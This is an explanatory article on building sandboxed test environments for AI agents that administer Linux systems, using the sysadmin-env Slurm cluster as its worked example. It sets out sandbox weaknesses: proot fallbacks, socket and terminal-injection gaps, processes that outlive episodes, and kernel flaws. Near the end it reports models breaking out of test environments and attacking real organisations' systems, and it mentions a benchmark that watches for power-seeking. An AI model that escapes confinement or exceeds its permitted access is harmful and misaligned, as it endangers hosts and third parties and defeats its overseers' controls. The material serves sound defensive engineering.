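# Sandboxed test environments for AI agents that administer computer systems

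## What a systems administration test environment contains

A systems administration test environment is an isolated copy or imitation of a computer system in which an AI agent can work on a fault without risking any real service. An agent is a language model that issues commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. The tasks come from the daily work of people who run servers. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which covers the automatic generation of practice tasks, lists three kinds of systems administration work: managing services and scheduled jobs; configuring routing, firewalls and DNS (the system that turns names into network addresses); and looking after filesystems and backups.

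Most of these environments measure whether the agent repairs the broken system, but a few measure its conduct. In *SysAdmin* (2026), models maintain and troubleshoot Linux systems while evaluators watch for signs of power-seeking, such as storing tools in a directory for use in later tasks.

A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. A process can open a file, send a network packet or start another process only by making a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Root is the administrator account, which can change almost anything on an ordinary Linux machine. A container is a group of processes with their own view of the files, the network and other processes, which the kernel provides through a feature called namespaces. These processes still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole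 computer and has its own kernel. It separates the programs inside it from the host more firmly than a container does, but usually uses more memory and takes longer to start.

### The episode and its four parts

An episode is one attempt at one task. The agent gets a short description of the problem and sends a shell command. The environment runs the command and returns the output, which the agent uses to choose its next command. This continues until the agent finishes or runs out of steps or time. A program called the grader then returns a score. *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses the same order for coding agents. It starts each trial in a fresh sandbox, lets the agent work, and then runs code to check the final state. Real operations are not divided into episodes, and the *SRE-Marathon* (2026) benchmark tests agents continuously, with a fixed set of 44 alert rules.

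*Concepts*, the guide to OpenEnv, an open-source framework for agent environments, describes a loop with two main calls. `reset` starts a new episode and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns a new observation, a numeric reward and a flag showing whether the episode has ended.

A systems administration test environment needs four parts: a starting state with a planted fault, a confined shell for the agent's commands, a reset that restores the starting state before the next episode, and a grader. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 failures in live systems, uses a slightly different division. It defines a problem as a tuple $P = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{O})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the system, $\mathcal{I}$ the tools through which the agent observes and changes it, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of faults and $\mathcal{O}$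 the checks on the agent's diagnosis and repair. The tuple describes a single problem, so it omits the reset, which matters only when another episode follows.

The fault is the underlying defect, as distinct from the symptoms it causes. Some benchmarks use tools from chaos engineering, the practice of disturbing a system on purpose to see how well it keeps working. These tools can produce a symptom with no repairable cause. For example, if a tool keeps dropping network packets, the only fix is to stop the tool. Clark and colleagues therefore plant faults that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong port number in a configuration.

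A skill test needs a reset between attempts, because files or processes left over from one attempt change the task for the next agent and may leave it partly solved. *SysAdmin* instead runs a series of tasks in one persistent container to test whether a model carries something over from one task to the next.

### Why administration tasks are harder to host than code repair

Many of the existing tools for agent sandboxes were developed for code repair, where the agent receives a bug report and a repository and has to fix the bug. *SWE-World* (2026) identifies the state that changes in such a task as the repository's files and directories. This makes the result easy to move to another sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this when training coding agents. The training program extracts a patch (a list of the changed lines) from the agent's sandbox, applies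 it in a separate sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. Stray processes and altered system settings remain in the first sandbox.

The software requirements are often modest too. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most GitHub projects, especially those in Python, don't need major changes to the surrounding system. Their *SWE-MiniSandbox* replaces full container images with private directories and small sets of Python libraries, typically about 100 MB per task, and cuts preparation time to about a quarter of what containers need.

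A repaired server does not fit in a patch. Its condition depends on which processes are running, what the kernel holds in its routing table, which disks are attached and, often, what another machine is doing. Clark and colleagues make a related point about reliability work in general, that the outcome of a repair plan shows only at runtime. The environment then has to supply things that a code-repair sandbox can leave out:

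- **Root.** Restarting services and editing system files is administrator's work, so the agent needs at least the appearance of administrator rights. The evaluators, for their part, do not want it to have those rights on the host.
- **Running services.** A container usually starts one program and lacks the machinery that supervises services on a full Linux system. The container sandbox in *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), a security benchmark for command-line agents, omits that machinery, cannot reboot and does not allow new kernel modules. A task such as "make sure this service comes back after a reboot" has no direct equivalent there.
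- **A network and several machines.** Many faults show on one machine and originate on another.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on production applications running under Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across machines. Its small Kubernetes cluster requires privileged containers, which popular agent sandboxes do not permit. It therefore uses cloud virtual machines with 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and builds a fresh cluster on each one, which adds to the cost. The largest application has 45 services. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a compatibility problem with a stricter sandbox, gVisor, which handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. The model's developers at first isolated all their tasks with gVisor. As they added more complex tasks, including ones with several containers, a growing share ran into Linux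 features that gVisor did not fully reproduce.

### The running example: a drained node in a Slurm cluster

Simulating most of a multi-machine problem takes far fewer resources than running it on real machines. In April 2026, the hackathon team huggingmenfordays did this in *sysadmin-env* and published the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The project contains nine tasks, six of which concern a simulated computing cluster, also called EnterpriseHPC-v0. It is the example here because anyone can read the whole source and trace each part to the line of code that implements it.

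The project is not a good source on how well agents perform. Its blog post, *teaching an llm to sre*, describes an agent that reliably repairs the cluster after about 100 training steps. But the training figures in *pitch*, huggingmenfordays' script for a short presentation, are an "expected trajectory" and not measurements.

Slurm shares out a cluster's machines, called nodes, among its users' jobs. `slurmd` is the Slurm program that runs the jobs on each compute node. systemd is the service manager on most Linux systems, and administrators use its `systemctl` command to start, stop and inspect services. munge is the authentication service that nodes use to confirm who sent a message, based on a secret key they share. A drained node is one that Slurm has closed to new jobs. According to CoreWeave's *Drain and undrain Slurm nodes*, the cloud company drains nodes that fail a periodic health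 check. Sometimes a person then has to find out why a node failed.

In the `hpc_outage` task, the simulated cluster has 224 processor cores and two nodes, a login node and a compute node called `compute-01`. Users normally reach the cluster through a web portal, Open OnDemand. The portal now returns error 502, which means that a server got no valid response from another server behind it. `compute-01` is drained and its `slurmd` has failed. The cause of all this is the route file for `compute-01`'s network card, a text file that contains an invalid network mask, the wrong gateway and the wrong device name.

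A successful repair takes about eight commands:

1. `sinfo` lists the nodes and shows `compute-01` as drained.
2. `squeue` lists the jobs and shows a simulation stuck in the queue.
3. `ssh compute-01` opens a shell on the compute node.
4. `cat`, applied to the route file, shows the bad settings.
5. `printf` overwrites the file with four correct lines.
6. `systemctl restart slurmd` restarts the failed service, and the node becomes idle, Slurm's word for healthy and free to take jobs.
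7. `exit` returns to the login node.
8. `curl` requests the portal's front page, which now answers with code 200, meaning success.

The agent has up to 90 commands and ten minutes. The project's server also ends an episode immediately, with a penalty, if a command matches any of a list of destructive patterns, such as deleting the whole filesystem. The fault varies across the other cluster tasks. In `hpc_munge`, for instance, the agent has to repair both the broken route and the wrong file permissions on the munge key.

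This cluster uses stubs in place of all Slurm programs. The stubs are small programs, named after the real commands, that read and change a file holding the cluster's state. The team says the real Slurm services would use too much memory per episode and add timing noise that disrupts training. The stubs also make the task more like code repair, since most of what matters about the cluster is in files.

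### Realism, reset speed and isolation strength

Three properties are enough to compare a simulation like this with a live cluster.

Realism is how closely the environment's responses match the real system's, whatever the agent does. This is hard to achieve because an environment can respond correctly throughout the expected repair but incorrectly to other commands. `hpc_outage` is slightly unrealistic even on the expected path. Kambli's *How-To Recover a Slurm Node Drained Due to Full Root Disk* describes a real case at the cloud company Crusoe in which a drained node takes no new jobs until somebody has both cleared the disk and manually resumed the node. In the simulation, correcting the file and restarting `slurmd` is enough. An agent that learned only from the simulation could leave a real node drained.

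Reset speed is how quickly the environment returns to its starting state for another episode. Sysadmin-env's developers report a median reset time of 2.4 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues have to deploy a cluster and wait until its services are ready before they start timing the agent.

Isolation strength is how hard it is for a process inside the sandbox to affect the host, the network, other episodes or the grader. Ordinary containers do not provide the strongest isolation. Yan and colleagues run model-written code as root in containers that share a kernel with other workloads, and they explicitly do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

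### Evaluation and training

How much each property matters depends on what the score is for. In an evaluation, people use the score to draw conclusions about the agent, so the number of episodes can be small, but each result has to be valid. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 episodes over 20 tasks, with up to an hour for each episode. A few minutes of set-up is tolerable when episodes are that long. Before accepting a task, they checked that a reference repair passed and that doing nothing failed. The best agent configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

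In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training program uses the scores to adjust it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Yan and colleagues counted 3.1 million sandboxes across 122 training runs in two weeks. Setting up that many would take almost six years of machine time at one minute each, or about two hours at 2.4 milliseconds each. Set-up is only part of the time a sandbox uses, however. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action.

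The same infrastructure can serve both training and evaluation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a single platform used to train and evaluate DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1. An incorrect score in an evaluation misleads its readers, while one used in training changes the model wrongly or fails to change it.

The sysadmin-env team had the second problem. Its training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at a task and reinforces those that did better than the rest. The training code counted an attempt as solved only if a single step earned a reward of at least 1.0, but the step that completed a repair earned only about 0.4. Every attempt therefore counted as a failure, even if the agent had fixed the cluster, and there were no differences between attempts for GRPO to use until the team corrected the test on 23 April.

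## How an unprivileged sandbox confines commands

An unprivileged sandbox is an isolated environment for running commands, which an ordinary Linux user can set up without an administrator's help. Inside it, the agent can act as root without gaining root's powers on the host. Sysadmin-env builds its sandboxes with bubblewrap, a small program run as `bwrap`. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also run shell commands under bubblewrap, according to an April 2026 tutorial from the hosting company Upsun.

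An unprivileged sandbox relies on two kinds of kernel feature. Namespaces change which files, processes and networks a command can find. Capabilities, seccomp and Landlock restrict what it can do with them.

### Six types of namespace

| Namespace | What a process has without it | What it has with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Its ordinary user number and no administrator powers | Possibly user number 0 (root), with powers that stop at the edge of the namespace |
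| Mount | The host's directory tree | Its own tree, assembled from chosen directories |
| Process | A list of the host's processes, and the ability to stop those of the same user | A list of the sandbox's processes only, numbered from 1 |
| Network | The host's network connections, addresses and ports | Its own set of ports and no connection to the outside |
| Hostname | The host's name | A name of its own |
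| Control group | The full names of the host's control groups | Names that start from its own group |

According to bubblewrap's *README.md*, the program always creates a mount namespace, and the other types are optional.

A control group is a set of processes. The kernel measures the group's memory and processor use and can limit both. The control group namespace hides the names of the groups but doesn't set limits. Sysadmin-env's `bwrap` command doesn't set any either, so an agent's command can use as much memory as the server's own container allows.

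The namespaces also close gaps in one another. Upsun shows that clearing the environment variables before running an agent's command, a common way to keep passwords and API keys from the agent, is not enough on its own. The command could still read the variables of every other process under the same user through `/proc`, the directory in which the kernel lists running processes. On Upsun's platform, adding a user namespace blocked those reads.

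### How an ordinary user becomes root inside

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, which a process can hold separately. For example, `CAP_SYS_TIME` lets a process set the clock, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` lets it mount filesystems and perform many other operations. A process holds its capabilities within a particular user namespace.

Kerrisk (2023), in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, demonstrates the first step with a program that user 1000 runs. The program enters a new user namespace and immediately has every capability there. Its user number, however, reads 65534, which is what the kernel returns when it has no mapping between the numbers inside and outside. The next step is to write that mapping to a file called `uid_map`:

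```
0 1000 1
```

The first number is a user inside the namespace, the second is the matching user outside, and the third is how many consecutive users the line covers. User 1000 is now root inside the namespace. The mapping has to be in place before the sandbox starts the agent's command because, according to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, a process that is not yet user 0 normally loses its capabilities when it starts another program.

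Whenever the sandbox's root user opens a file, the kernel converts its user ID back to 1000 and checks that user's permissions, so being root in the sandbox gives no extra access to the host's files.

The capabilities work only on resources that belong to the user namespace. If the sandbox also has its own hostname and mount namespaces, root inside it can change its hostname, attach a directory at another place in the tree, and mount certain filesystems, including temporary in-memory ones. Root inside the sandbox cannot set the clock, load a kernel module, create a device or mount a disk, because these operations affect the whole host.

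The agent's lack of privileges limits the faults that evaluators can plant without stubs. For example, the agent cannot correct a wrong clock, load a missing driver or mount a disk.

The sandbox also restricts changes to file ownership. An ordinary user can map only their own user ID into it, so the sandbox has one usable user and a command such as `chown munge` fails. The `hpc_munge` task avoids this problem because its fault is in the key's permissions, which the file's owner can change. If the key had the wrong owner instead, the agent could not fix it with the real `chown`. Tools such as rootless Docker overcome this limit with extra user IDs that the administrator reserves in advance.

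Some hosts do not let ordinary users create user namespaces. *Admin Hardening Options*, part of the documentation for an agent sandbox on Slurm clusters, gives the example of Ubuntu 24.04, whose default security policy stops bubblewrap from working until an administrator adds an exception.

### Seccomp and Landlock

Seccomp filters system calls. A program gives the kernel a set of rules, which the kernel applies to every later call by that program and its children. They cannot remove the rules. The rules can check the type of call and any numbers passed with it, but not text in the program's memory, such as a file path. Seccomp can therefore block a whole type of call but not the opening of one particular file. Upsun uses it as a second layer behind the namespaces, to block the kernel's debugging interface and a newer input/output interface called io_uring.

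Landlock restricts which files and TCP ports a process can use. An ordinary process can apply it to itself, and its children inherit the restrictions. Unlike a mount namespace, Landlock leaves the host's directory tree in place and denies access to parts of it. This makes Landlock a poor fit for administration tasks, since an agent that has to repair `/etc` needs its own `/etc`.

As *Admin Hardening Options* describes, Landlock in Linux 6.11 and earlier also cannot stop a process from connecting to a Unix socket, an endpoint through which programs on one machine communicate. On a cluster, an agent confined only by Landlock could use munge's socket to submit Slurm jobs that run outside the sandbox, or use the user's own systemd instance to run any command without restrictions. Bubblewrap prevents both if the sandbox's directory tree leaves out those sockets.

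Sysadmin-env uses neither seccomp nor Landlock. Any filtering of system calls has to come from the container in which the server runs.

### The command that sysadmin-env builds

The project's HTTP server wraps each of the agent's commands in a long `bwrap` command. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the program's manual page, `bwrap` starts from an empty directory tree and applies the filesystem options in the order given. The main options, in sysadmin-env's order, are:

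- **`--bind`** makes the episode's directory tree the root directory. The code calls this tree "merged" because it combines the task's original files with the agent's changes.
- **`--proc`, `--dev` and `--unshare-pid`** create a process namespace, a matching `/proc` and a minimal set of devices.
- **`--tmpfs /tmp`** provides a private, empty `/tmp` in memory.
- **`--unshare-uts` and `--hostname`** give the machine the name "sandbox". A similar option adds a control group namespace if the kernel supports it.
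- **`--die-with-parent`** kills the sandbox if `bwrap` or the server dies.
- **`--clearenv`** removes the server's environment variables. The command then sets three harmless ones, including `PATH`, the list of directories in which the shell looks for programs.
- **`--uid 0` and `--gid 0`** make the agent's command run as root.
- **`--cap-drop ALL`** removes all capabilities.
- **`--unshare-net`** separates the network, but only for tasks that ask for it.
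- **`--ro-bind`**, repeated for up to 11 host paths such as `/usr/bin` and `/lib`, adds the host's programs and libraries as read-only directories.

The command ends by starting a shell in the root directory with the agent's text as its input.

The read-only directories come after the merged tree, so they cover anything the task has put in the same places. Nothing covers `/usr/local/bin`, which holds the stubs and comes first in `PATH`. An agent that types `systemctl` runs a stub, while `cat` runs the host's real program. Using the host's programs avoids copying a Linux system for every episode, but the agent can't install software in the usual way, because a package manager would have to write to `/usr/lib`, which is read-only.

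An agent running as root without capabilities lacks most of root's powers. The `id` command prints user 0, and the agent can edit the task's files because, outside the sandbox, it runs as the user who owns them. Unlike real root, however, it cannot mount anything, and if a file's permissions deny its owner read access, the agent must change them before it can read the file.

The manual gives an empty set of capabilities as the default, but the source code, *bubblewrap.c* (Larsson, 2016), makes an exception for root. If root runs `bwrap` without any capability option, the function that should drop the capabilities returns early and leaves them in place. Programs in a Docker container run as root by default, so including the option that drops capabilities is a sensible precaution.

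The cluster tasks relax this rule. Their `ssh` stub imitates a second machine by starting another `bwrap` inside the first, which requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. huggingmenfordays therefore grant that capability, along with an explicit user namespace. The capability lets the agent rearrange the directory tree it sees, so the read-only directories offer weaker protection than in the other tasks.

Without protection, a sandboxed program can insert keystrokes into the terminal from which `bwrap` was started, and the shell there may run them. Arch Linux recommends preventing this by either starting a new terminal session for the sandbox or using seccomp to block one particular system call. Sysadmin-env does neither. This matters mainly on a developer's own machine, where the developer may start the server by hand from a terminal. A hosted server usually has no terminal attached.

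### What happens when the host refuses

The sandbox code tests the host before an episode and has two fallbacks, both weaker than the full command.

The first is for hosts that do not allow a new `/proc`, a restriction Upsun describes as common in unprivileged containers. On these hosts, Sysadmin-env gives the agent a read-only view of the surrounding system's `/proc` and does not create a process namespace. Claude Code's sandbox has an optional mode for the same situation, which also uses the outer `/proc` but keeps the process namespace. On Upsun's platform, a command in that mode could see the command lines of outside processes but could not read their environment variables or memory.

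If `bwrap` cannot run at all, the code looks for proot, which uses the kernel's debugging interface to intercept a program's system calls and rewrite the file paths in them. When the agent opens `/etc/nginx/nginx.conf`, proot changes the path to the copy of that file in the episode's tree. Proot needs no namespace or special permission.

Proot is not a security barrier, because the agent's command still runs as an ordinary process of the server's user, with access to the host's network and process list. Proot cannot make the host's program directories read-only, so the agent can change any file there that the server's user can change. All episodes share the host's `/tmp`. The code that builds the proot command ignores the setting for network separation, so a task that specifies an isolated network, such as `network_broken`, runs on the host's network instead.

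Users could easily miss the switch to proot because the server names the chosen program in its log but not in the observations it returns to the client. Two groups could run the same task with very different isolation and report comparable scores. Setting `OPENENV_SANDBOX_BACKEND` to `bwrap` is safer for anyone running untrusted models, because the sandbox then fails with an error instead of switching to proot.

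### Why background processes do not survive

The HTTP server starts a new `bwrap` for every command, so the agent's files persist between commands but its processes do not. Suppose the agent starts a real web server in the background. *bubblewrap.c* shows what happens next:

1. The shell starts the web server in the background and exits.
2. Process 1 in the sandbox, a small helper that `bwrap` created, detects the exit and passes the result to the `bwrap` process outside.
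3. The outer `bwrap` process exits.
4. Because of `--die-with-parent`, the kernel kills process 1.
5. The kernel kills everything else in a process namespace when process 1 dies, including the web server.

Without `--die-with-parent`, process 1 would wait until the last background process had finished, and the web server would keep running.

The clean-up depends on the process namespace, which the fallback for a restricted `/proc` removes. Without it, the parent's death kills only the command that `bwrap` started directly, so a process that the agent has properly detached can keep running after the command and even the episode have ended. Keeping the process namespace, as Claude Code's sandbox does, would fix this.

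Each command runs in a new sandbox and starts in the root directory, so a `cd` in one command does not affect the next. Shell variables are also lost between commands, as are files in `/tmp`, because each sandbox gets a new `/tmp`. An agent that backs up a configuration file to `/tmp` before editing it will lose the backup when the command ends.

The simple tasks work despite all this because their services are not real processes. In `nginx_crash`, for instance, the web server counts as running if a particular file contains the word "running". A task with a real service would need a different setup.

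### The interactive wrapper and port 8080

The project can also run episodes through a wrapper for Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. huggingmenfordays recommends this wrapper for training. It starts one `bwrap` process with an interactive shell and sends all of the agent's commands to that shell, so the current directory, variables and background processes last for the whole episode. At the start, the wrapper also launches the simulated Open OnDemand portal as a real background process that listens on port 8080.

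The wrapper turns network separation off, and the code suggests that this is so it can check the portal's status. It does this after each command by running `curl` in a separate sandbox. If separation were on, each sandbox would have its own network namespace, with its own version of the local address 127.0.0.1, and the check would never reach the portal.

The result is that all episodes on a host share its network, and only one process can listen on port 8080. Consider two episodes that run in parallel:

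1. The first episode starts its portal, which takes the port.
2. The second starts its own portal, which fails because the port is in use. The error goes into a log file.
3. The second episode checks port 8080 and gets an answer from the first episode's portal. The wrapper accepts any answer of 200 or 502 as proof that its own portal is ready.

From then on, the second agent gets information about the first agent's cluster. The portal should return 200 once the route file is correct. But if the second agent corrects its file while the first cluster is still broken, it still gets 502 and may undo a good repair. If the first agent finishes its repair first, the second may get 200 before repairing anything.

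The reward stays correct because the wrapper calculates it from the files in each episode's own tree. The error can still distort training, since the model learns from attempts in which the portal's responses were unrelated to the model's actions. The project's local training example uses groups of four attempts. If all four ran at once on one host, three would have no portal of their own.

huggingmenfordays describe the simulation as correct under parallel training and have two safeguards for it. Locks prevent two programs from changing the cluster's state file at the same time, and since 23 April the HTTP server has given each episode its own identifier, so that parallel attempts no longer overwrite each other's sandboxes. Neither affects the port. Running each environment in its own container would solve the problem, because every container normally has its own network namespace and therefore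 its own port 8080. Giving each episode a different port would also work, but would leave the agents on the host's network.

The restricted `/proc` makes this worse. The wrapper detaches the portal from its shell, so without a process namespace, an old portal can keep running after its episode ends and still hold the port when the next episode starts.

### Sandlock: confinement without a new directory tree

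In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a sandbox that needs neither root nor a mount namespace. They designed it for agents that run many short commands among a developer's files on their workstation.

Sandlock uses Landlock or seccomp to enforce rules inside the kernel when they can be decided in advance, as with a list of readable directories. When a decision depends on what the program does at runtime, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

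A network connection is an example of the second kind. The sandboxed program makes a call to connect to an address stored in its memory. If the supervisor checked the address and then let the call continue, another thread could replace the address between the check and the connection. The supervisor therefore makes its own copy of the address, checks the copy, and opens the connection on the program's behalf.

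The supervisor can also capture file changes. It redirects the program's writes to a separate directory and combines those files with the originals when the program reads. At the end, the user can keep or discard the changes, which makes a reset possible without an overlay filesystem.

Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program. Running `/bin/echo`, which prints its input and exits, took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and about 44 times as long in Docker. They took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up, on a machine with a Ryzen 5 5500U laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18.

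The figure covers Sandlock's default fixed rules but not capturing file changes, which a test environment would need in order to reset. It also gives little basis for comparing Sandlock with bubblewrap. Wang and Zheng list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, but the timing experiment they describe covers only Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined program.

Even if bubblewrap does take 30 milliseconds to start for each command, the difference from Sandlock would hardly matter for sysadmin-env. An `hpc_outage` episode can last ten minutes and allows 90 commands. Start-up for all 90 would take 2.7 seconds with bubblewrap and about half a second with Sandlock.

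Unlike sysadmin-env, Sandlock can limit memory and the number of processes. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a program that tried to exceed either limit failed, and all ten of their checks on files, network access and resources passed. These were simple checks of whether each rule worked, not attempts to break out. The memory limit counts the memory that a program requests through certain system calls, and Wang and Zheng consider control groups stronger against a program that deliberately tries to get around the limit. They also state that Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel vulnerabilities.

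Sandlock could not replace much of what bubblewrap does. An administration task needs a directory that acts as a separate machine, with its own root user, hostname and process list. Sandlock's rules only specify what a program may use on the existing machine.

Landlock could be more useful on hosts that don't allow user namespaces, where sysadmin-env now falls back to proot. It could supply the protection that proot lacks, but it doesn't provide a directory tree, so a sandbox would need both. In principle, the sandbox could apply Landlock's rules first and then start proot under them, if the host's kernel is recent enough. Sandlock itself won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12.

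## What a shared kernel and an open network leave exposed

Isolation in a test environment has to protect the host, the outside network, the other episodes and the grader. A process that takes control of the host can usually reach everything else running on it, including other episodes and any grader. The network needs separate protection because an agent that cannot harm the host may still be able to contact any computer on the internet.

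### The host kernel as the only barrier

The host's kernel enforces namespaces, capabilities, seccomp and Landlock. If a flaw in the kernel lets a process get around them, no `bwrap` option will help. Ordinary containers have the same weakness.

Eitan Geiger of Red Hat demonstrated this in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), using a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. A test program changed a harmless marker file from inside a container that had Landlock, seccomp and a network filter switched on. A second container, started from the same image on the same machine, then read the changed version. When Geiger repeated the test inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the file stayed intact in both places. Red Hat sells the microVM product used in the test, but the result is what one would expect from the two designs.

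Sysadmin-env depends on the kernel in a similar way. All its episodes on a host read the same copy of `/usr/bin`, and only the kernel prevents the agent from changing that copy.

Some agents can find unknown flaws on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

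### Why distributions restrict user namespaces

Unprivileged user namespaces make the kernel easier to attack. An ordinary user who is root inside one can mount certain filesystems and configure a private network, which runs kernel code that used to be open only to administrators. The user can then try to exploit any bug in that code. Ubuntu's announcement of its restrictions on these namespaces cites a Google report in which 44% of the observed exploits needed them. That figure doesn't measure how likely a particular sandbox is to fail.

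Dropping the agent's capabilities does not remove this exposure, because a process needs no capabilities to create another user namespace and gets a full set inside it. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option prevents processes in the sandbox from creating more user namespaces.

Some Linux distributions have a single switch that turns off user namespaces for every program, which breaks the programs that rely on them. Ubuntu instead restricts user namespaces through AppArmor, a kernel security system with separate rules for each program, so programs with a suitable AppArmor profile can still use them. Ubuntu 23.10 offered this restriction as an option, and version 24.04 turns it on by default.

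Bubblewrap has no such profile by default. Ubuntu's developers explain in the Launchpad bug entry *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that `bwrap` can start any program in a new user namespace, so a malicious program could avoid the restriction by launching itself through `bwrap`.

On an affected host, `bwrap` stops with an error such as "setting up uid map: Permission denied". An administrator has two ways to make it work:

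- **Add a profile for `bwrap`.** *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) gives a short one. It reopens the loophole that Ubuntu's developers described, but programs that do not go through `bwrap` stay restricted.
- **Turn the restriction off for the whole machine.** This takes one line in a settings file and a reboot. The Ubuntu release notes, as a message in Launchpad's mailing-list archive quotes them, warn that the machine then loses its protection against exploits of this kind.

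Either is reasonable on a machine used only for tests. On a shared cluster, the administrator has other users to protect and may refuse both. Sysadmin-env would then fall back to proot, so protecting the kernel this way would weaken the rest of the sandbox.

Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* discusses three ways to bypass the restriction, which the security company Qualys found. It lists extra settings that help against two of them, and the developers plan to enable those settings by default in later releases.

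### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's. Suppose the agent uses `cat` to read a configuration file:

1. `cat` makes a system call to open the file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call.
3. gVisor's own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, works out which file the path refers to and whether `cat` may read it.
4. If gVisor needs something from the host, such as data from the disk, it makes its own, more limited request to the host's kernel.
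5. gVisor returns the result to `cat`.

The agent's programs therefore have little direct contact with the host's kernel. An agent would normally have to break gVisor before it could exploit a flaw in that kernel.

The difficulty is that gVisor has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux closely enough for ordinary software to work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe how the Chinese technology company tested this. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers ran 74,379 test cases both in ordinary containers and in gVisor, then fixed many of the differences they found. These are the pass rates for the whole set and for three of its ten parts:

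| Test cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (89) | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 100% | 99.60% | 100% |
| Multi-SWE-RL (7,046) | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that gVisor now causes almost no loss of correctness. That seems right for code repair, which makes up nearly all of the set. But in the total, gVisor's higher scores on some parts offset its lower scores on others. Terminal-Bench 2, which tests varied tasks in a Linux terminal, is the closest of the ten benchmarks to systems administration. After the fixes, gVisor passed 87 of the 89 cases in it, while ordinary containers passed all of them. Two failures are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are a reason to test administration tasks separately.

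Several of the faults that Tencent's engineers fixed affected tools that administrators use. `lsblk`, which lists disks, looked for kernel information that gVisor did not provide. `lsof`, which lists open files, relied on records that gVisor left incomplete. `tmux`, which keeps terminal sessions open, used almost a whole processor core in every agent container while idle. A code-repair agent may never notice these problems, but an agent looking for the cause of a slow server could easily mistake the busy `tmux` process for the planted fault.

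The Beam developers' difficulties with gVisor are another reason for caution. An evaluator can check a task by running its reference repair both under gVisor and in an ordinary container. The ordinary container is needed because some failures have nothing to do with gVisor. For example, Tencent's engineers found that a software build that often failed under gVisor also failed in five of seven attempts in an ordinary container.

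gVisor also makes system calls slower. Tan and colleagues do not say by how much, though the delay was large enough to expose timing bugs in some of the software they tested. It probably matters less for an agent that runs short commands, since the sandboxes in Amazon's traces spent most of their lifetime waiting for the model.

### MicroVMs: a separate kernel for each sandbox

In a microVM, the agent's system calls go to a real Linux kernel that serves only that sandbox. This kernel reaches the outside through a few virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card, which a program on the host provides. The processor's virtualisation hardware separates the microVM's memory from the host's. An agent that takes over its own kernel controls one disposable machine. It needs another flaw, in the virtual devices or the hardware separation, to take over the host.

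This design suits systems administration particularly well because the agent can safely have nearly all of root's real powers. Evaluators can introduce faults that an unprivileged sandbox would prevent, such as a wrong system clock.

MicroVMs use more memory, because each needs its own kernel, and they can be harder to host. Tan and colleagues report that they have to run on bare-metal hosts, which are physical machines that the cloud provider has not divided into virtual ones. Tencent chose gVisor partly for this reason, since gVisor runs inside a regular virtual machine, which is much cheaper to rent. Some cloud providers allow one virtual machine inside another, so the limit depends on the provider.

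### Choosing a barrier with the Inspect toolkit

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plugins, each of which runs the agent's commands in a different kind of sandbox:

- **Docker Compose** runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with.
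- **Kubernetes** handles more complex environments and adds or removes containers as needed.
- **Proxmox** runs full virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations.

Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so evaluators can change the barrier without rebuilding the whole evaluation.

The institute's guidance treats isolation as three separate choices. Tooling isolation limits what the model can run, host isolation keeps it from affecting the host machine, and network isolation controls which other systems it can contact. For `hpc_outage`, the agent needs a full shell but no internet access. How much host isolation it needs depends on how capable the model is and what else runs on the machine.

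### The 2026 incidents: real systems within reach

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testing company Irregular had built the test environments, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated company's network. Some of these simulated networks had a route to the internet when they should have had none.

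Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, affecting three organisations. Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access. In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the models attacked that website when they had trouble reaching the simulated target.

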